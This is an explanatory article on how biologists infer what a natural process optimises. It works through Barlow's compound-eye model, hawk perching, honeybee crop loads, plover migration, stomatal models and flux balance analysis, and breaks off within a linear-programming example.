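# Inferring what a natural process optimises: optimality models and how they are tested

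## Optimality models and the inverse question

An optimality model is a mathematical model that calculates the best form or behaviour for a system, given what the system could do and what counts as best. Biologists have applied such models at every scale of life, from protein folding to whole ecosystems. Engineers know what a bridge is for before they design it, but nobody set a goal for a bird's wing or a bee's eye. Both still work well enough to suggest that some process has improved them over time. Biologists usually have to infer what that process was improving, mostly from the organisms themselves.

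### The parts of an optimality model

An optimality model needs a set of options, such as all the widths a lens could have. It also needs constraints on what the system can do, such as a maximum power output or a fixed amount of tissue. The options that satisfy the constraints form the feasible set. The model also needs an objective, the quantity to maximise or minimise, which is usually called a "cost function" when it is minimised. In *Generalized Inverse Optimal Control and its Application in Biology*, Banga and Sager (2024) write the model as finding the option y in the feasible set Y that minimises the objective φ(y). The same form covers maximising a quantity, which is equivalent to minimising its negative.

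In evolutionary work the objective usually stands in for fitness, a measure of expected genetic contribution to later generations. Behavioural ecologists call such a stand-in a currency, and net energy gained per second is a common one. In *Optimization principles, revisited*, the physicist William Bialek (2026) illustrates why biologists need stand-ins. Some receptor cells in the retina can register single photons, which lets an animal look for food and mates on darker nights, but these cells are among the most metabolically active in the body. Physiologists might be able to estimate how much energy the cells use, but nobody knows how to weigh that against the benefit. Without that comparison, it is unclear what evolutionary theory predicts about such cells.

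The forward problem is to find the optimum for a given objective and constraints. The inverse problem starts from observed behaviour or structure and looks for an objective for which it would be optimal. Banga and Sager illustrate both with a car. In the forward problem, one works out how to accelerate, change gear and steer to get from A to B in the least time, within the limits of the track and the engine. In the inverse problem, an observer records the car's position and velocity and tries to tell whether the driver is saving time or energy.

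A solution to the forward problem can be mistaken for a solution to the inverse one. The Roman scholar Varro conjectured that bees build hexagonal cells because hexagons store honey with the least wax. A rival explanation of his day was that the cells have six sides because bees have six legs. In 1999 the mathematician Thomas Hales proved that a hexagonal grid divides a plane into equal areas with the least total boundary. His theorem shows that the comb is optimal for an idealised version of Varro's objective, but evidence about bees is needed to determine whether saving wax shaped the comb.

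An inverse problem can have unknowns other than the objective. Banga and Sager allow parts of the feasible set to be unknown as well. Fayet and Houston, in *A critical evaluation of the index of patch quality*, examine a method that assumes optimal behaviour and infers the animal's surroundings. Researchers use the way an animal dives for food to calculate how rich the underwater patch must be. The main weakness Fayet and Houston identify is the gain function, the assumed formula for the energy the animal obtains. If that formula is wrong, so is the estimate of the patch. Similarly, when researchers infer an objective, an error in the constraints can lead them to the wrong one.

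For this reason, Bialek sets several requirements for any proposal that organisms maximise some quantity X. The proposal needs an exact mathematical definition of X, and one intuitive idea may have several candidate definitions. It also needs a theory of what limits X. Ideally, researchers can measure X and compare it with the theoretical maximum. The proposal should also yield predictions about the system that independent experiments can check.

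### Barlow's insect eye

In 1952 the physiologist Horace Barlow invited his readers to "Imagine the problems concerned in designing an eye for an insect", and then solved a simple version of the problem. *The design of compound eyes* (1991) recounts that this was unusual. Biologists of the time tried to work out what an organ did, and rarely designed one.

A compound eye consists of many small units. Each has its own lens, or facet, points in a slightly different direction, and supplies roughly one point of the image. Barlow treated the head as a sphere of radius R covered with lenses of width d, and asked which width gives the sharpest image.

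Lens spacing sets one limit. Neighbouring lenses a distance d apart on a sphere of radius R point in directions that differ by d/R radians. The eye cannot resolve much finer detail than this, which favours small lenses, since more of them fit on the head. Diffraction sets the other limit. Light spreads out when it passes through a narrow opening, so a lens of width d blurs each point over an angle of about λ/d, where λ is the wavelength. This favours large lenses. On a head with a radius of 1 millimetre, in light with a wavelength of 0.5 micrometres, lenses 10 micrometres wide have a spacing of about 0.6 degrees and a diffraction blur of about 2.9 degrees. Lenses 50 micrometres wide have a spacing of about 2.9 degrees and a blur of about 0.6 degrees.

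The best width lies in between. Adding the two angles gives a total blur of d/R + λ/d. The slope of this sum with respect to d is 1/R − λ/d², which is zero when d² = λR. The optimum is therefore

d* = √(λR)

and at this width the two angles are equal. Adding their squares instead gives the same answer. For the 1-millimetre head, d* is about 22 micrometres, and neighbouring lenses point about 1.3 degrees apart.

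The formula predicts that if one insect's head has four times the radius of another's, its lenses should be twice as wide. If the larger eye were a magnified copy of the smaller one, its lenses would be four times as wide, and if eyes grew only by adding lenses, the width would stay the same. Barlow measured insects with heads of many sizes at the natural history museum in Cambridge and found that lens width increases with the square root of head radius.

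This comparison across species is stronger evidence than a match in any one species, because an error in a constant such as the wavelength would shift the predicted widths for all of Barlow's insects by the same factor and leave the square-root relation intact. The physicist Richard Feynman applied the same argument as Barlow to a single kind of bee in his introductory lectures a decade later. Using a radius of 3 millimetres and a wavelength of 400 nanometres, he calculated a width of 35 micrometres, against a textbook value of 30. In the recorded lecture he had started with 500 nanometres, which gives nearly 40, and then argued for a shorter wavelength. The change was reasonable, because bees see ultraviolet light, but it shows how much the choice of inputs can improve the fit when there is only one number to match.

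Eyes are a favourable case for optimality models. *The design of compound eyes* points out that physicists understand light precisely enough to analyse the limits on an eye's design, and that no comparable knowledge exists for livers and kidneys, or even for ears and noses.

Barlow's objective, the sharpness of the image, stops applying when something else limits vision first. In dim light, the limit is the number of photons, which arrive at random. A lens that collects 100 photons in a glimpse measures brightness with an uncertainty of about 10 per cent, and one that collects 10,000 measures it to 1 per cent. A wider lens can then be worth having even though it makes the image coarser. Fast, twisting flight also limits vision, because the scene moves while the receptors are still responding. If an insect turns at 100 degrees per second and its receptors take 10 milliseconds to respond, every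 point is smeared over a full degree, so packing the lenses more closely would sharpen the image very little. Only large, slow insects that fly in the midday sun should therefore come close to the diffraction limit. Bialek judges this prediction correct in outline.

Researchers can check this prediction with the eye parameter, which is the width of a facet multiplied by the angle between neighbouring facets. On Barlow's sphere this is d × d/R, and since d² = λR at the optimum, the optimal eye parameter is λ, whatever the size of the head. A fuller calculation for lenses in a hexagonal pattern puts the limit at about 0.58λ, or 0.29 micrometres for the wavelength used above. Horridge (1978), in *The separation of visual axes in apposition compound eyes*, measured facets and angles in a range of insects and crustaceans. A sand wasp that hunts in bright sun had an eye parameter of about 0.3 micrometres,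 practically at the limit. Species active at twilight had values as high as 2 to 4 micrometres. At a value of 3, the facets are about three times as wide as they would be if a head of that size had eyes optimised only for sharpness. The housefly, which turns quickly in flight, has an eye parameter about 4.5 times the diffraction limit.

Butterflies show a similar pattern. *Visual acuity and sensitivity increase allometrically with body size in butterflies* compares four species whose body mass spans almost two orders of magnitude. Larger species had wider facets and smaller angles between them, as Barlow's model predicts, and the eye parameter stayed fairly constant. The exception was a twilight species, whose eye parameter was notably large in places in the forward-facing part of the eye. That species was also the largest of the four, so the comparison cannot fully separate the effects of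 dim light and body size.

Light levels and turning speeds indicate beforehand which species should depart from the limit and in which direction, which limits the use of exceptions to protect the objective from contrary data. This prediction is still weaker than the square-root law unless someone also calculates the size of the departure. Some researchers have changed the objective from the sharpness of the image to the amount of information the eye gathers. *Investments in photoreceptors compete with investments in optics to determine eye design* examines how an eye should divide its resources between the lenses and the receptors behind them. Barlow's spherical model has no such budget, and explains the width of the lenses while taking the size of the eye as given.

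### Tuning a model and inferring an objective

Scientists also use optimisation to tune models, and the computation is much the same. Most models contain parameters that nobody can measure directly, so researchers search for the values that bring the model's output closest to the data. The cost function is then the mismatch between model and data. The researcher chooses it, and it does not imply that the system itself is optimal. Hydrologists, for example, tune river models this way without assuming that a river has an objective.

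Tuning uses the data during optimisation, searching for the parameters θ that minimise the distance between the data and the model's output m(θ). Objective inference uses the data only after the model has been optimised. Doncieux, Liénard and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-objective analysis of computational models*, describe the procedure for natural processes that themselves perform some kind of optimisation. Researchers build an idealised model that is general enough to behave in many ways, and define several cost functions as candidate objectives, φ₁, φ₂ and so on. They optimise the model for each one in turn, finding the option y₁ that is best for φ₁, the option y₂ that is best for φ₂, and so on. They then measure how far each optimum lies from data on the real system, and the cost function whose optimum is closest becomes the favoured hypothesis.

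The inverse question of what a natural process optimises arises for bird migration, the placement of neurons and bone tissue. Researchers have asked it about bone to study how the tissue adapts to mechanical demands. They start with the bone's structure and do not know in what sense, if any, it is optimal, whereas an engineer designing a beam starts with the aim and looks for the structure.

The insect eye shows why the order matters. Fitting a curve of the form d = aR^b to Barlow's museum specimens would have given a value of b near one half, but no reason for it. Barlow derived the one half from an objective and two facts about optics, so the specimens could have contradicted his prediction. Inference becomes more like tuning each time a researcher adjusts the constraints, or a constant such as the wavelength, after seeing how far the optimum is from the data. Doncieux and colleagues note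 that the procedure can test hypotheses about the search space as well as the objective. A poor match therefore does not show which of the two was wrong.

### From optimal design to reverse optimality

General claims about optimal organisms are older than methods for testing them. In the 1960s the mathematical biologist Nicolas Rashevsky proposed that an organism has the best possible design, in terms of material and energy, for the functions it must perform. Robert Rosen extended the idea in what Banga and Sager consider arguably the first monograph on optimality principles in biology. He suggested that optimal control theory, the mathematics of steering a system optimally over time, could explain how bodies keep themselves stable, but he gave no worked examples.

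Researchers applied optimality models to animal behaviour in the 1970s. An animal has to decide when to feed, court and sleep, and McFarland (1977), in *Decision making in animals*, argued that one can write down the optimal strategy mathematically and compare it with what the animal does. One of his cases was the newt, which courts under water and has to stop to breathe at the surface. He analysed its mating behaviour with Pontryagin's maximum principle, a theorem that gives the conditions the best course of action must meet at every moment.

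McFarland also saw the use of working backwards, by assuming that the observed behaviour is optimal and inferring the objective from it. This approach is known as reverse optimality. For the newt, it would mean starting from the recorded timing of courtship and breathing, and finding the weight on interrupted courtship, relative to lack of oxygen, that would make that timing optimal. Because this method starts from the assumption that there is an objective, it cannot by itself show that the animal optimises anything.

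The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith addressed that assumption in a 1978 review, *Optimization Theory in Evolution*. He held that researchers who test an optimality model take it as a working assumption, rather than test, that nature optimises. They test particular hypotheses about which forms are possible, what selection favours and how offspring inherit the trait, and revise one of these when a prediction fails. Maynard Smith conceded that this is risky, because an ingenious biologist can nearly always find a revision that fits.

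Reverse optimality spread slowly to other fields. In metabolism, a pathway might maximise the output of some product, minimise the time needed to switch from one state to another, or minimise the stock of intermediate substances, and it is seldom clear in advance which of these objectives matters. Banga and Sager report that researchers have traditionally found the objective through slow rounds of guessing and experiment. As of 2024, they knew of only one earlier proposal in molecular biology for inferring objectives from measurements over time.

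An inferred objective also raises the question of what did the optimising. *The roots of rationality* surveys several processes that can lead to good solutions. Natural selection changes a population over generations, as heritable variants become more common when their bearers leave more descendants. Learning changes the behaviour of one animal during its life, as the animal repeats what has worked and drops what has not. Physiological regulation adjusts the state of a body from moment to moment through feedback, as when the pupil widens in poor light. These processes can improve different things, and any of them could explain why a newt times its breaths well. The timing alone does not show which one is responsible, but comparing experienced newts with newts that have never courted would at least show how much of it is learned.

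## Comparing candidate objectives with observed behaviour

Researchers who cannot yet say which process shaped a behaviour can still ask which objective describes it best. They usually follow the method that Doncieux and colleagues outlined, which in practice has six steps:

1. Researchers fix the model and its constraints, so that every objective has the same feasible set.
2. They list the rival objectives, preferably before they have seen the data.
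3. They solve the forward problem for each objective.
4. They choose which features of the behaviour to compare, and how to measure the distance between an optimum and the data.
5. They compare the distances, allowing for variation between individuals and occasions.
6. They change the more doubtful assumptions and check whether the same objective still fits best.

Observed behaviour can distinguish between candidate objectives only if their optima differ. Pomerenk and Breuer (2026), in *A minimal wake–vortex model explains formation flight of flapping birds*, calculated where one ibis should fly behind another to benefit from the air set in motion by the leader's wings. The position that minimises the force the follower must produce is almost the same as the one that minimises the power it needs, so recorded positions could hardly favour one objective over the other. The optima were much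 further apart in a study of hawks landing on a perch.

### Harris' hawks swooping to a perch

KleinHeerenbrink, France and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization of avian perching manoeuvres*, flew four captive Harris' hawks between two perches for food, in a hall with 20 motion-capture cameras. One was an experienced adult female, and the others were young males that had flown very little. The perches were 1.25 metres high and 5, 7, 9 or 12 metres apart. The young birds flapped straight across at first, but soon began to swoop, diving off the first perch with several powerful wingbeats and then gliding up to the second. After each bird had made 100 practice flights, the researchers recorded 1,585 flights and excluded nine of them as outliers.

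They summarised each flight by its lowest point, which is roughly where the hawk stops flapping and starts to glide. On average, this point was 61 per cent of the way from one perch to the other, and that share did not change detectably with the distance between them.

The model treats the hawk as a point with mass m and divides the flight into two phases. During the dive, power P and lift L are constant. During the glide, power is zero and lift is constant at a different value. Newton's second law then gives the changes in the bird's speed V and in the angle γ at which it is climbing:

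dV/dt = (P/V − D)/m − g sin γ

dγ/dt = (L/m − g cos γ)/V

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity and D is the drag, which the researchers estimated using wind-tunnel measurements from the same species. In the first equation, a hawk gains speed when its thrust P/V exceeds the drag or when it is heading downwards. In the second, its path curves upwards when it has more lift than it needs to fly straight.

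The main constraint is that the simulated hawk must reach the perch at the real bird's average landing speed, which was 2.3 to 2.5 metres per second. For a given power, the possible switching points form a single line, and each point on it determines the whole flight. The researchers gave each hawk the power that brought its line closest to the observed switching points. Because they fitted the line to the data in this way, its closeness to the data is not evidence for any objective. The test of an objective is whether it predicts where along the line the hawks switched.

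KleinHeerenbrink and colleagues first considered two objectives. The hawks might have been saving energy, since they were usually panting by the end of a session, or saving time, since predators often have only a brief chance to feed. Power is constant in the model, so energy is P multiplied by the duration of the dive. The flight that uses the least energy has a short, flat powered phase and a long glide, while the quickest flight has a long, shallow powered dive and a short glide. Neither resembles the hawks' deep swoop. The researchers had expected a dive to save time by building up speed early, but shortening the slow glide saves more. A deep dive also uses more energy, because the bird needs more lift to climb out.

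KleinHeerenbrink and colleagues then proposed that hawks minimise the distance they fly after stalling. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle, and the bird loses much of its control. The lift coefficient, C_L = 2L/(ρV²S), measures the lift L a wing must produce relative to its area S, its speed V and the air density ρ. At half the speed, the same lift requires four times the coefficient. One of the young males weighed 0.66 kilograms and had 0.19 square metres of wing. To produce lift equal to its weight, it would need a coefficient of 4 at 3.7 metres per second and more than 10 at its landing speed of 2.3 metres per second. The researchers counted the hawk as stalled wherever the glide required a coefficient above 4, and looked for the switching point that minimised the distance flown after stalling.

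The result was a deep swoop. With the perches 12 metres apart, the observed switching points differed from the predicted ones on average by 0.52 per cent of the perch spacing (about 6 centimetres) horizontally and 0.41 per cent (about 5 centimetres) vertically. Neither difference was statistically distinguishable from zero. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the horizontal difference extends to 2 per cent, or 24 centimetres.

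The threshold of 4 is somewhat arbitrary, but lowering it by one unit moved the predicted point by at most 1.5 per cent of the perch spacing. Constant lift and power are more doubtful assumptions, because a real hawk can vary both. The researchers therefore estimated the time and energy of the actual flights and found that both were higher than the model's minima. A real hawk has more options than the simulated one, so its true minima should be at least as low. If the drag formula is about right, this strengthens the case against time and energy as objectives. Most of the real flights did better than the model's optimum on stall distance, as expected if hawks vary their lift to delay stalling. However, this also means that the flights closely match the optimum for a simulated bird that is more limited than a real hawk.

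Maynard Smith's warning about ingenious revisions applies here, because KleinHeerenbrink and colleagues tested stall distance on the same flights that had ruled out time and energy. This makes the match weaker evidence, but a large bird has an independent reason to avoid stalling near a perch, and one definition with one threshold fitted four birds at four distances. Correctly predicting flights that nobody had yet recorded, for example between perches of unequal height, would be stronger evidence.

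The researchers also accept that the hawks might minimise some combination of time and energy, but they set this possibility aside because they had no prior expectation of how the hawks would weigh the two. Saving energy favours an early switch to gliding and saving time favours a late one, so a weighted sum could have its optimum in between, where the hawks did switch. A single weighting that fitted every bird and distance would be a serious rival to stall distance, but if each distance needed its own weighting, the combination would only redescribe the flights. The study is therefore strong evidence against the hawks minimising time alone or energy alone, and weaker evidence that they minimise stall distance. The young birds picked up the swoop during practice, so its immediate source is learning, though evolution may also have shaped what they learn.

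### Honeybee crop loads

A honeybee carries nectar home in its crop, a pouch in front of the stomach. Bees often leave with the crop only partly full, even when the flowers still hold plenty of nectar. In *Honeybees maximize efficiency by not filling their crop*, Schmid-Hempel, Kacelnik and Houston (1985) asked which of two currencies would make this the best policy.

Suppose that a bee gains G joules on a trip, spends C joules and takes T seconds, counting the time it spends in the hive before leaving again. The two currencies are

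net rate = (G − C)/T

efficiency = (G − C)/C

Both take the net gain, but the first divides it by time and the second by the energy spent.

In the experiment each flower was worth about 10 joules. Schmid-Hempel and colleagues assumed that an unloaded bee uses 0.0334 watts in flight and that each milligram of nectar adds about 1 per cent. They assumed one eighth of the flight cost for a bee on a flower or in the hive. On average, the bees flew for 23 seconds each way, spent 12 seconds on each flower and stayed 235 seconds in the hive. With 20 seconds of flight between flowers, the model gives these values:

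| Flowers visited | Gain G (joules) | Cost C (joules) | Time T (seconds) | Net rate (watts) | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 9.6 | 581 | 0.156 | 9.4 |
| 19 | 190 | 17.4 | 869 | 0.199 | 9.9 |
| 55 | 551 | 56.9 | 2,021 | 0.245 | 8.7 |

The bee spends time and energy on the journey and the stay in the hive once per trip, so at first each extra flower spreads these over more nectar and improves both currencies, efficiency and net rate. As the load grows, each flight between flowers uses more energy. Efficiency peaks at 19 flowers, while net rate is still rising when the crop is full, at about 55.

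To test these predictions, the researchers trained 12 marked bees to visit artificial flowers 30 metres from the hive, and refilled each flower after every visit. A sliding cover kept the bees in the air between flowers, for an average of about 4 seconds for some bees and up to 50 for others. The researchers calculated both optima for each bee from its own timings. The bees visited far fewer flowers than would have maximised net rate, but the number they visited did not differ significantly from the most efficient number.

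The match with efficiency is looser than that result suggests. The line that best relates the observed number of visits to the predicted number is

observed = 0.66 × predicted + 8.3

On this line, a bee whose most efficient load is 10 flowers visits about 15, and one whose most efficient load is 40 visits about 35. The statistical test compared average differences, in which errors of opposite sign cancel. Still, efficiency was clearly the better currency, even when the researchers doubled or halved the assumed energy expenditure. Leaving out the time in the hive brought the net-rate prediction closer to the data, but efficiency still fitted significantly better.

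It was less clear why a bee should maximise efficiency, since net rate had fitted better in Kacelnik's earlier work on starlings carrying food to their nestlings. Schmid-Hempel and colleagues found a possible reason in evidence that a worker bee's flight metabolism deteriorates the more it flies. Suppose each trip uses C joules and gathers G. If a worker can spend K joules on foraging before it wears out, it can make K/C trips and bring home a net K(G − C)/C joules over its life, which is K times its efficiency. If it is limited instead to a fixed number of foraging hours, its lifetime total is its net rate multiplied by those hours.

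The table shows the difference. With a budget of 10,000 joules, a bee that visits 19 flowers per trip brings home about 99,000 joules in 139 hours, while a bee that fills its crop brings home 87,000 joules in 99 hours. Smaller loads are therefore better for the colony if workers wear out before they run out of time. Biologists have also suggested that a bee's risk of dying rises with the energy it spends, which would favour saving energy for a similar reason. Researchers can test both explanations without measuring crop loads, by checking whether bees that work harder die sooner.

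Higginson and Gilbert (2004) note that more recent work on foraging bees had usually assumed that evolution maximised efficiency. By then, however, new measurements had cast doubt on a constraint in the original model, the extra energy needed to carry nectar. Without that constraint, efficiency in the experiment would also have been highest with a full crop, and partial loads would be evidence against both currencies.

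In *Changes in the metabolic rate of the foraging honeybee*, Moffatt (2000) measured the carbon dioxide from free-flying bees at an automatic feeder. Each time the flow of sugar doubled, the bees' metabolic rate rose by about 18 per cent and their final load by about 25 per cent. The heavier load did not explain the rise in metabolic rate, because bees with the same weight in the crop used more energy when the sugar came faster. At low flow rates, their metabolic rate stayed constant during a visit even as the crop filled. Moffatt suggested that the bees' motivation sets their metabolic rate, and concluded that the efficiency hypothesis had lost support. On Moffatt's view, bees return with partial loads to exchange information at the hive more often. Schmid-Hempel and colleagues had mentioned that explanation but left it aside to see how far energy alone could account for the behaviour.

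Other measurements of how much energy bees use to carry loads have given mixed results, so the question remains open. Researchers have also disagreed about how air temperature affects the energy used in flight, a dispute that *A thermal performance curve perspective explains decades of disagreements* (2024) tries to resolve. The effect of temperature matters less here because efficiency equals G/C − 1, so the most efficient load shifts if only the energy used per milligram of nectar changes, but not if all energy use is multiplied by the same factor.

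### Time and energy in migrating plovers

Migrating birds alternate between flying and stopping to feed. They might organise the journey to minimise either the energy they use or the time they take. Hedh and Hedenström (2023), in *Consequences of migratory distance, habitat distribution and season on the migratory process*, compared these two objectives by counting the flights of common ringed plovers tracked from southern Sweden to winter quarters roughly 1,300 to 3,000 kilometres away. In autumn the birds made 4.5 flights on average. Either objective could produce about that number if the birds refuelled slowly and found new feeding sites easily, so the count did not distinguish between them.

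Hedenström and Hedh (2024), in *Seasonal patterns and processes of migration in a long-distance migratory bird*, looked instead at how the length of a stop relates to the length of the next flight. They studied a close relative, the little ringed plover. Their predictions start from a formula for the distance Y that a bird can fly on a fuel load f, where f is a fraction of its lean body mass:

Y = c(1 − 1/√(1 + f))

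The constant c depends on the bird's shape and on how well it converts fuel into flight. The 2023 study set c at 15,000 kilometres. With that value, a fuel load of 20 per cent carries the bird about 1,300 kilometres and a load of 40 per cent about 2,300. Doubling the fuel does not double the range, because the bird also has to carry the extra fuel.

A bird that minimises energy use should take on the fuel load that gives it the most distance per unit of fuel, counting the energy it uses to find and settle at each new site. This load does not depend on how fast the bird can feed, so if settling takes the same energy everywhere, the bird should leave every site with the same load and fly the same distance each time.

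A bird that minimises time should leave when another day of feeding would add no more distance than it can expect to cover per day over the rest of the journey. If it puts on a fraction k of its lean mass each day, its range grows at the rate

dY/dt = (ck/2)(1 − Y/c)³

which falls as the range increases. Suppose that the bird can expect to cover 100 kilometres a day. At a site where it gains 2 per cent a day, it should stay about 16 days and then fly 1,900 kilometres. At a site where it gains 3 per cent, it should stay 24 days and fly about 3,550 kilometres. If an energy minimiser's best load also gave a range of 1,900 kilometres, it would stay 16 days at the poorer site and 10 at the richer one, and fly 1,900 kilometres from each. Minimising time thus makes long flights follow long stops, while minimising energy makes the length of the flight independent of the stop.

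Hedenström and Hedh fitted plovers with loggers weighing at most 1.25 grams, which recorded when the birds were flapping. The data covered 20 autumn and 19 spring migrations, mostly between Sweden and Africa south of the Sahara. They left out the first flight of each season because they could not tell when the bird had begun to fuel for it. Among the remaining flights, longer ones followed longer stops, and they rejected pure energy minimisation.

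The researchers also tested how flights should change over the season. If feeding improves along the route, a time minimiser should start with short flights and make longer ones later. If feeding gets worse, it should do the reverse. The plovers' flights became longer during autumn and shorter during spring. This matches time minimisation if food becomes more plentiful along the route in autumn and scarcer in spring, which they considered highly likely but did not measure.

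These tests need less exact information than predicting the number of flights, for which Hedh and Hedenström had to assign values to c, to the fuelling rate and to the time and energy spent settling. The predicted link between stops and flights holds over a wide range of those values, much as Barlow's square-root law holds for any wavelength.

The link could still have another cause. A bird about to cross a sea or desert has to fuel for longer and fly further, whatever its objective. In the 2023 study, most of the plovers with the longest autumn journeys made one flight of more than 20 hours, probably across the Bay of Biscay. Hedenström and Hedh chose the little ringed plover partly because it can find stopping places along much of its route, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Their birds also often flew on two to seven nights in a row and stopped during the day, probably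 without taking on much fuel. A bird trying only to save time would have little reason to do this, although the researchers suggest that daytime heat, turbulence and predators could explain it. The results are therefore stronger evidence against a constant fuel load than they are evidence that plovers minimise time.

### Stomata and the penalty for losing water

Leaves take in carbon dioxide through small pores called stomata and lose water through the same pores. Opening them wider increases photosynthesis, but by less and less, and the plant loses more water. Many models predict the opening by maximising

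A(g) − Θ(g)

where g is the conductance, a measure of how easily gas passes through the pores, A is the carbon gained by photosynthesis, and Θ is a penalty. At the best opening, a small further increase in g adds as much to the penalty as to the gain, so dA/dg = dΘ/dg.

Modellers broadly agree on how to calculate the gain but disagree about the penalty. In a simple version, the penalty is a fixed amount of carbon for each unit of water lost. Other versions base it on the risk to the vessels that carry water through the plant. As leaves pull harder on water in dry soil, these vessels conduct water less well, and the supply can eventually fail. *Simulation of citrus foliar gas exchange across diverse meteorological conditions* (2026) cites evidence that such hydraulic risks may be a better measure of the penalty for open pores than the amount of water lost.

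Wang, Sperry and colleagues (2020), in *A theoretical and empirical assessment of stomatal optimization modeling*, compared the penalties in 10 models. They first checked each one against seven mathematical criteria that ensure a single, realistic optimum. A penalty that always rose more slowly than the gain, for instance, would leave the pores fully open in every condition, so it could be rejected without any measurements. They then tested the models on several sets of leaf measurements.

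*One Stomatal Model to Rule Them All* (Sabot, De Kauwe and colleagues, 2022) compares nine optimisation models and three empirical ones in a common framework, using measurements from 15 tree species in habitats from dry woodland to wet forest. The empirical models use a formula for how stomatal conductance responds to the environment and do not derive that response from an objective. More than half of the newer models matched the measured gas exchange about equally well.

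The models differed more in other respects. As the air became very dry, they closed the pores at rates ranging from 45 per cent below to 70 per cent above those observed. Two models matched the gas exchange well only by misjudging the leaves' water potential, a measure of how strongly a leaf pulls on its water. Their errors reached 11 megapascals, more than 100 times atmospheric pressure. Judged by gas exchange alone, these two models would have seemed as good as their rivals, so the choice of what to measure can matter as much as the choice of objectives.

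In *Generalized Stomatal Optimization of Evolutionary Fitness Proxies for Predicting Plant Gas Exchange*, Potkay, Cabon and colleagues (2025) argue that models with different objectives and timescales give similar predictions partly because researchers calibrate them on observations. Adjusting the strength of a penalty can compensate for using the wrong kind of penalty, at least under the conditions that supplied the data. The models' predictions may diverge under hotter or drier conditions.

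Potkay and colleagues also question the use of photosynthesis as the gain in most of the models. It serves as a proxy for fitness on the assumption that it is correlated with growth, but the two do not always change together over the minutes to hours in which stomata respond. Many models also maximise their objective at each moment, as if water used now had no effect on the water available later. Over a longer period, this policy achieves less of that objective than one that takes the future into account.

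Their alternative formula gives the best stomatal conductance when the objective is growth, survival, reproduction or anything else that depends on the plant's stores of water and carbon. Its predictions agree well with measurements on seedlings, saplings and mature trees. Because the formula is the same for all these objectives, this agreement cannot show which of them the stomata maximise.

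## Estimating the objective from the data

Comparing candidate objectives shows which one fits best, but the right one may not be among them. Researchers can instead calculate the objective from the data. They usually assume that it is a weighted sum of many quantities and solve for the weights. Much of this work concerns the metabolism of single cells, because biochemists know most of the reactions in several microbes and can measure how fast some of them run.

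### Flux balance analysis

A cell's metabolism is a network of chemical reactions that turns nutrients into energy and building materials. Flux balance analysis predicts the rates of these reactions, or fluxes, without a detailed model of any enzyme. The rates form a list v. The recipes of the reactions form a table S, with a row for each substance and a column for each reaction. An entry is positive if the reaction makes the substance and negative if it uses the substance. The problem is then to

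maximise c·v = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₙvₙ

subject to Sv = 0 and v_min ≤ v ≤ v_max

The equation Sv = 0 means the cell uses each internal substance as fast as it makes it. The bounds limit individual rates, for example because sugar is scarce or because a reaction can run in only one direction. The weights c define the objective. To represent maximising growth, most studies give all the weight to an artificial "biomass reaction", which consumes amino acids, fats and other components in the proportions found in real cells.

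Computers can solve this problem quickly even for a thousand reactions, because the objective and the constraints are linear. But several sets of rates often reach the same maximum, so an objective predicts a range of behaviour instead of a single set of rates.

Schuetz, Kuepfer and Sauer (2007), in *Systematic evaluation of objective functions for predicting intracellular fluxes in Escherichia coli*, tested how well optimality models predict reaction rates in the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Their network had 98 reactions and 60 substances, but ten ratios were enough to determine the state of the whole network. Each ratio is the share of a substance that takes a particular route at a branch point. Earlier experiments had measured these ratios by feeding the bacteria sugar containing a heavy form of carbon and tracing where the carbon went.

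Schuetz and colleagues combined 11 objectives with nine settings of the constraints, which gave 99 models. They ran each model for six growth conditions and calculated how far its ten ratios were from the measured ones, counting errors more heavily where the measurement was precise. No objective was best in every condition:

| Growth conditions | Acetyl-CoA turned into acetate | Best objective without extra constraints |
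|---|---|---|
| Plentiful glucose, with oxygen | 58% | ATP yield per unit of flux |
| Plentiful glucose, with nitrate instead of oxygen | 65% | ATP yield per unit of flux |
| Plentiful glucose, with neither | 34% | Several about equally good |
| Scarce glucose, slow growth | 0% | ATP yield or biomass yield |
| Scarce glucose, faster growth | 0% | ATP yield or biomass yield |
| Scarce ammonium | 4% | ATP yield or biomass yield |

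ATP is the molecule that powers most of a cell's work, and a yield is the amount produced per unit of glucose. Acetyl-CoA lies at a central branch point. When oxygen is available, the cell can burn it for a large amount of ATP or release it as acetate for much less. A bacterium that maximised its ATP yield would burn it, but the bacteria with plentiful glucose released more than half. The objective that predicted this was

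v_ATP / (v₁² + v₂² + … + vₙ²)

which rewards ATP production but penalises high rates throughout the network. Schuetz and colleagues suggest that the penalty reflects the expense of making enzymes, which is higher for longer pathways. When sugar is plentiful, a short and wasteful route may be worthwhile. When nutrients are scarce, this objective was "basically useless" without extra constraints.

The bacteria may keep the same objective even though the objective that best fits the data changes with conditions. A bacterium that always maximised its growth rate might use enzymes efficiently when sugar is plentiful and sugar efficiently when it is scarce, so each best-fitting objective could approximate growth maximisation under its own conditions. The comparison also favoured the ATP objectives in one respect, because Schuetz and colleagues gave the measured growth rate to those models but not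 to the models with biomass objectives.

The study also shows how a constraint can make up for a poor objective. When glucose and oxygen were plentiful, a model that maximised biomass yield could reproduce the release of acetate if the researchers capped oxygen uptake at 5 to 7 millimoles per gram of cells per hour, but the lowest measured limit was 11.5. Without that measurement, the adjusted model would have looked like good evidence that the cells maximise biomass yield.

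### From reaction rates back to weights

A small example shows what observed rates can reveal about the weights. Suppose a cell has two reactions, with rates v₁ and v₂, and maximises c₁v₁ + c₂v₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the weights. The reactions share a capacity of 10, so v₁ + v₂ ≤ 10. The first rate cannot exceed 6, and neither rate can be negative. An observer finds the rates (6, 4).

If these rates are optimal, moving capacity from the first reaction to the second cannot improve the total, so c₁ ≥ c₂. Leaving some capacity idle cannot improve it either, so c₂ ≥ 0. The observation therefore shows only that

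c₁ ≥ c₂ ≥ 0

The two reactions may matter equally, the first may matter a hundred times as much, or the second may not matter at all.

For a large network, researchers need a systematic way to find such conditions. Linear programming, the mathematics of optimising linear objectives under linear constraints, provides one. Every such problem has a twin, called its dual, which assigns a price to each constraint. The price is the amount by which the maximum would rise if the limit were one unit looser. Let p be the price of the shared capacity and q the price of the first reaction's own limit. At an optimum, the weight of each active reaction equals the total price of the limits it uses:

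c₁ = p + q

c₂ = p

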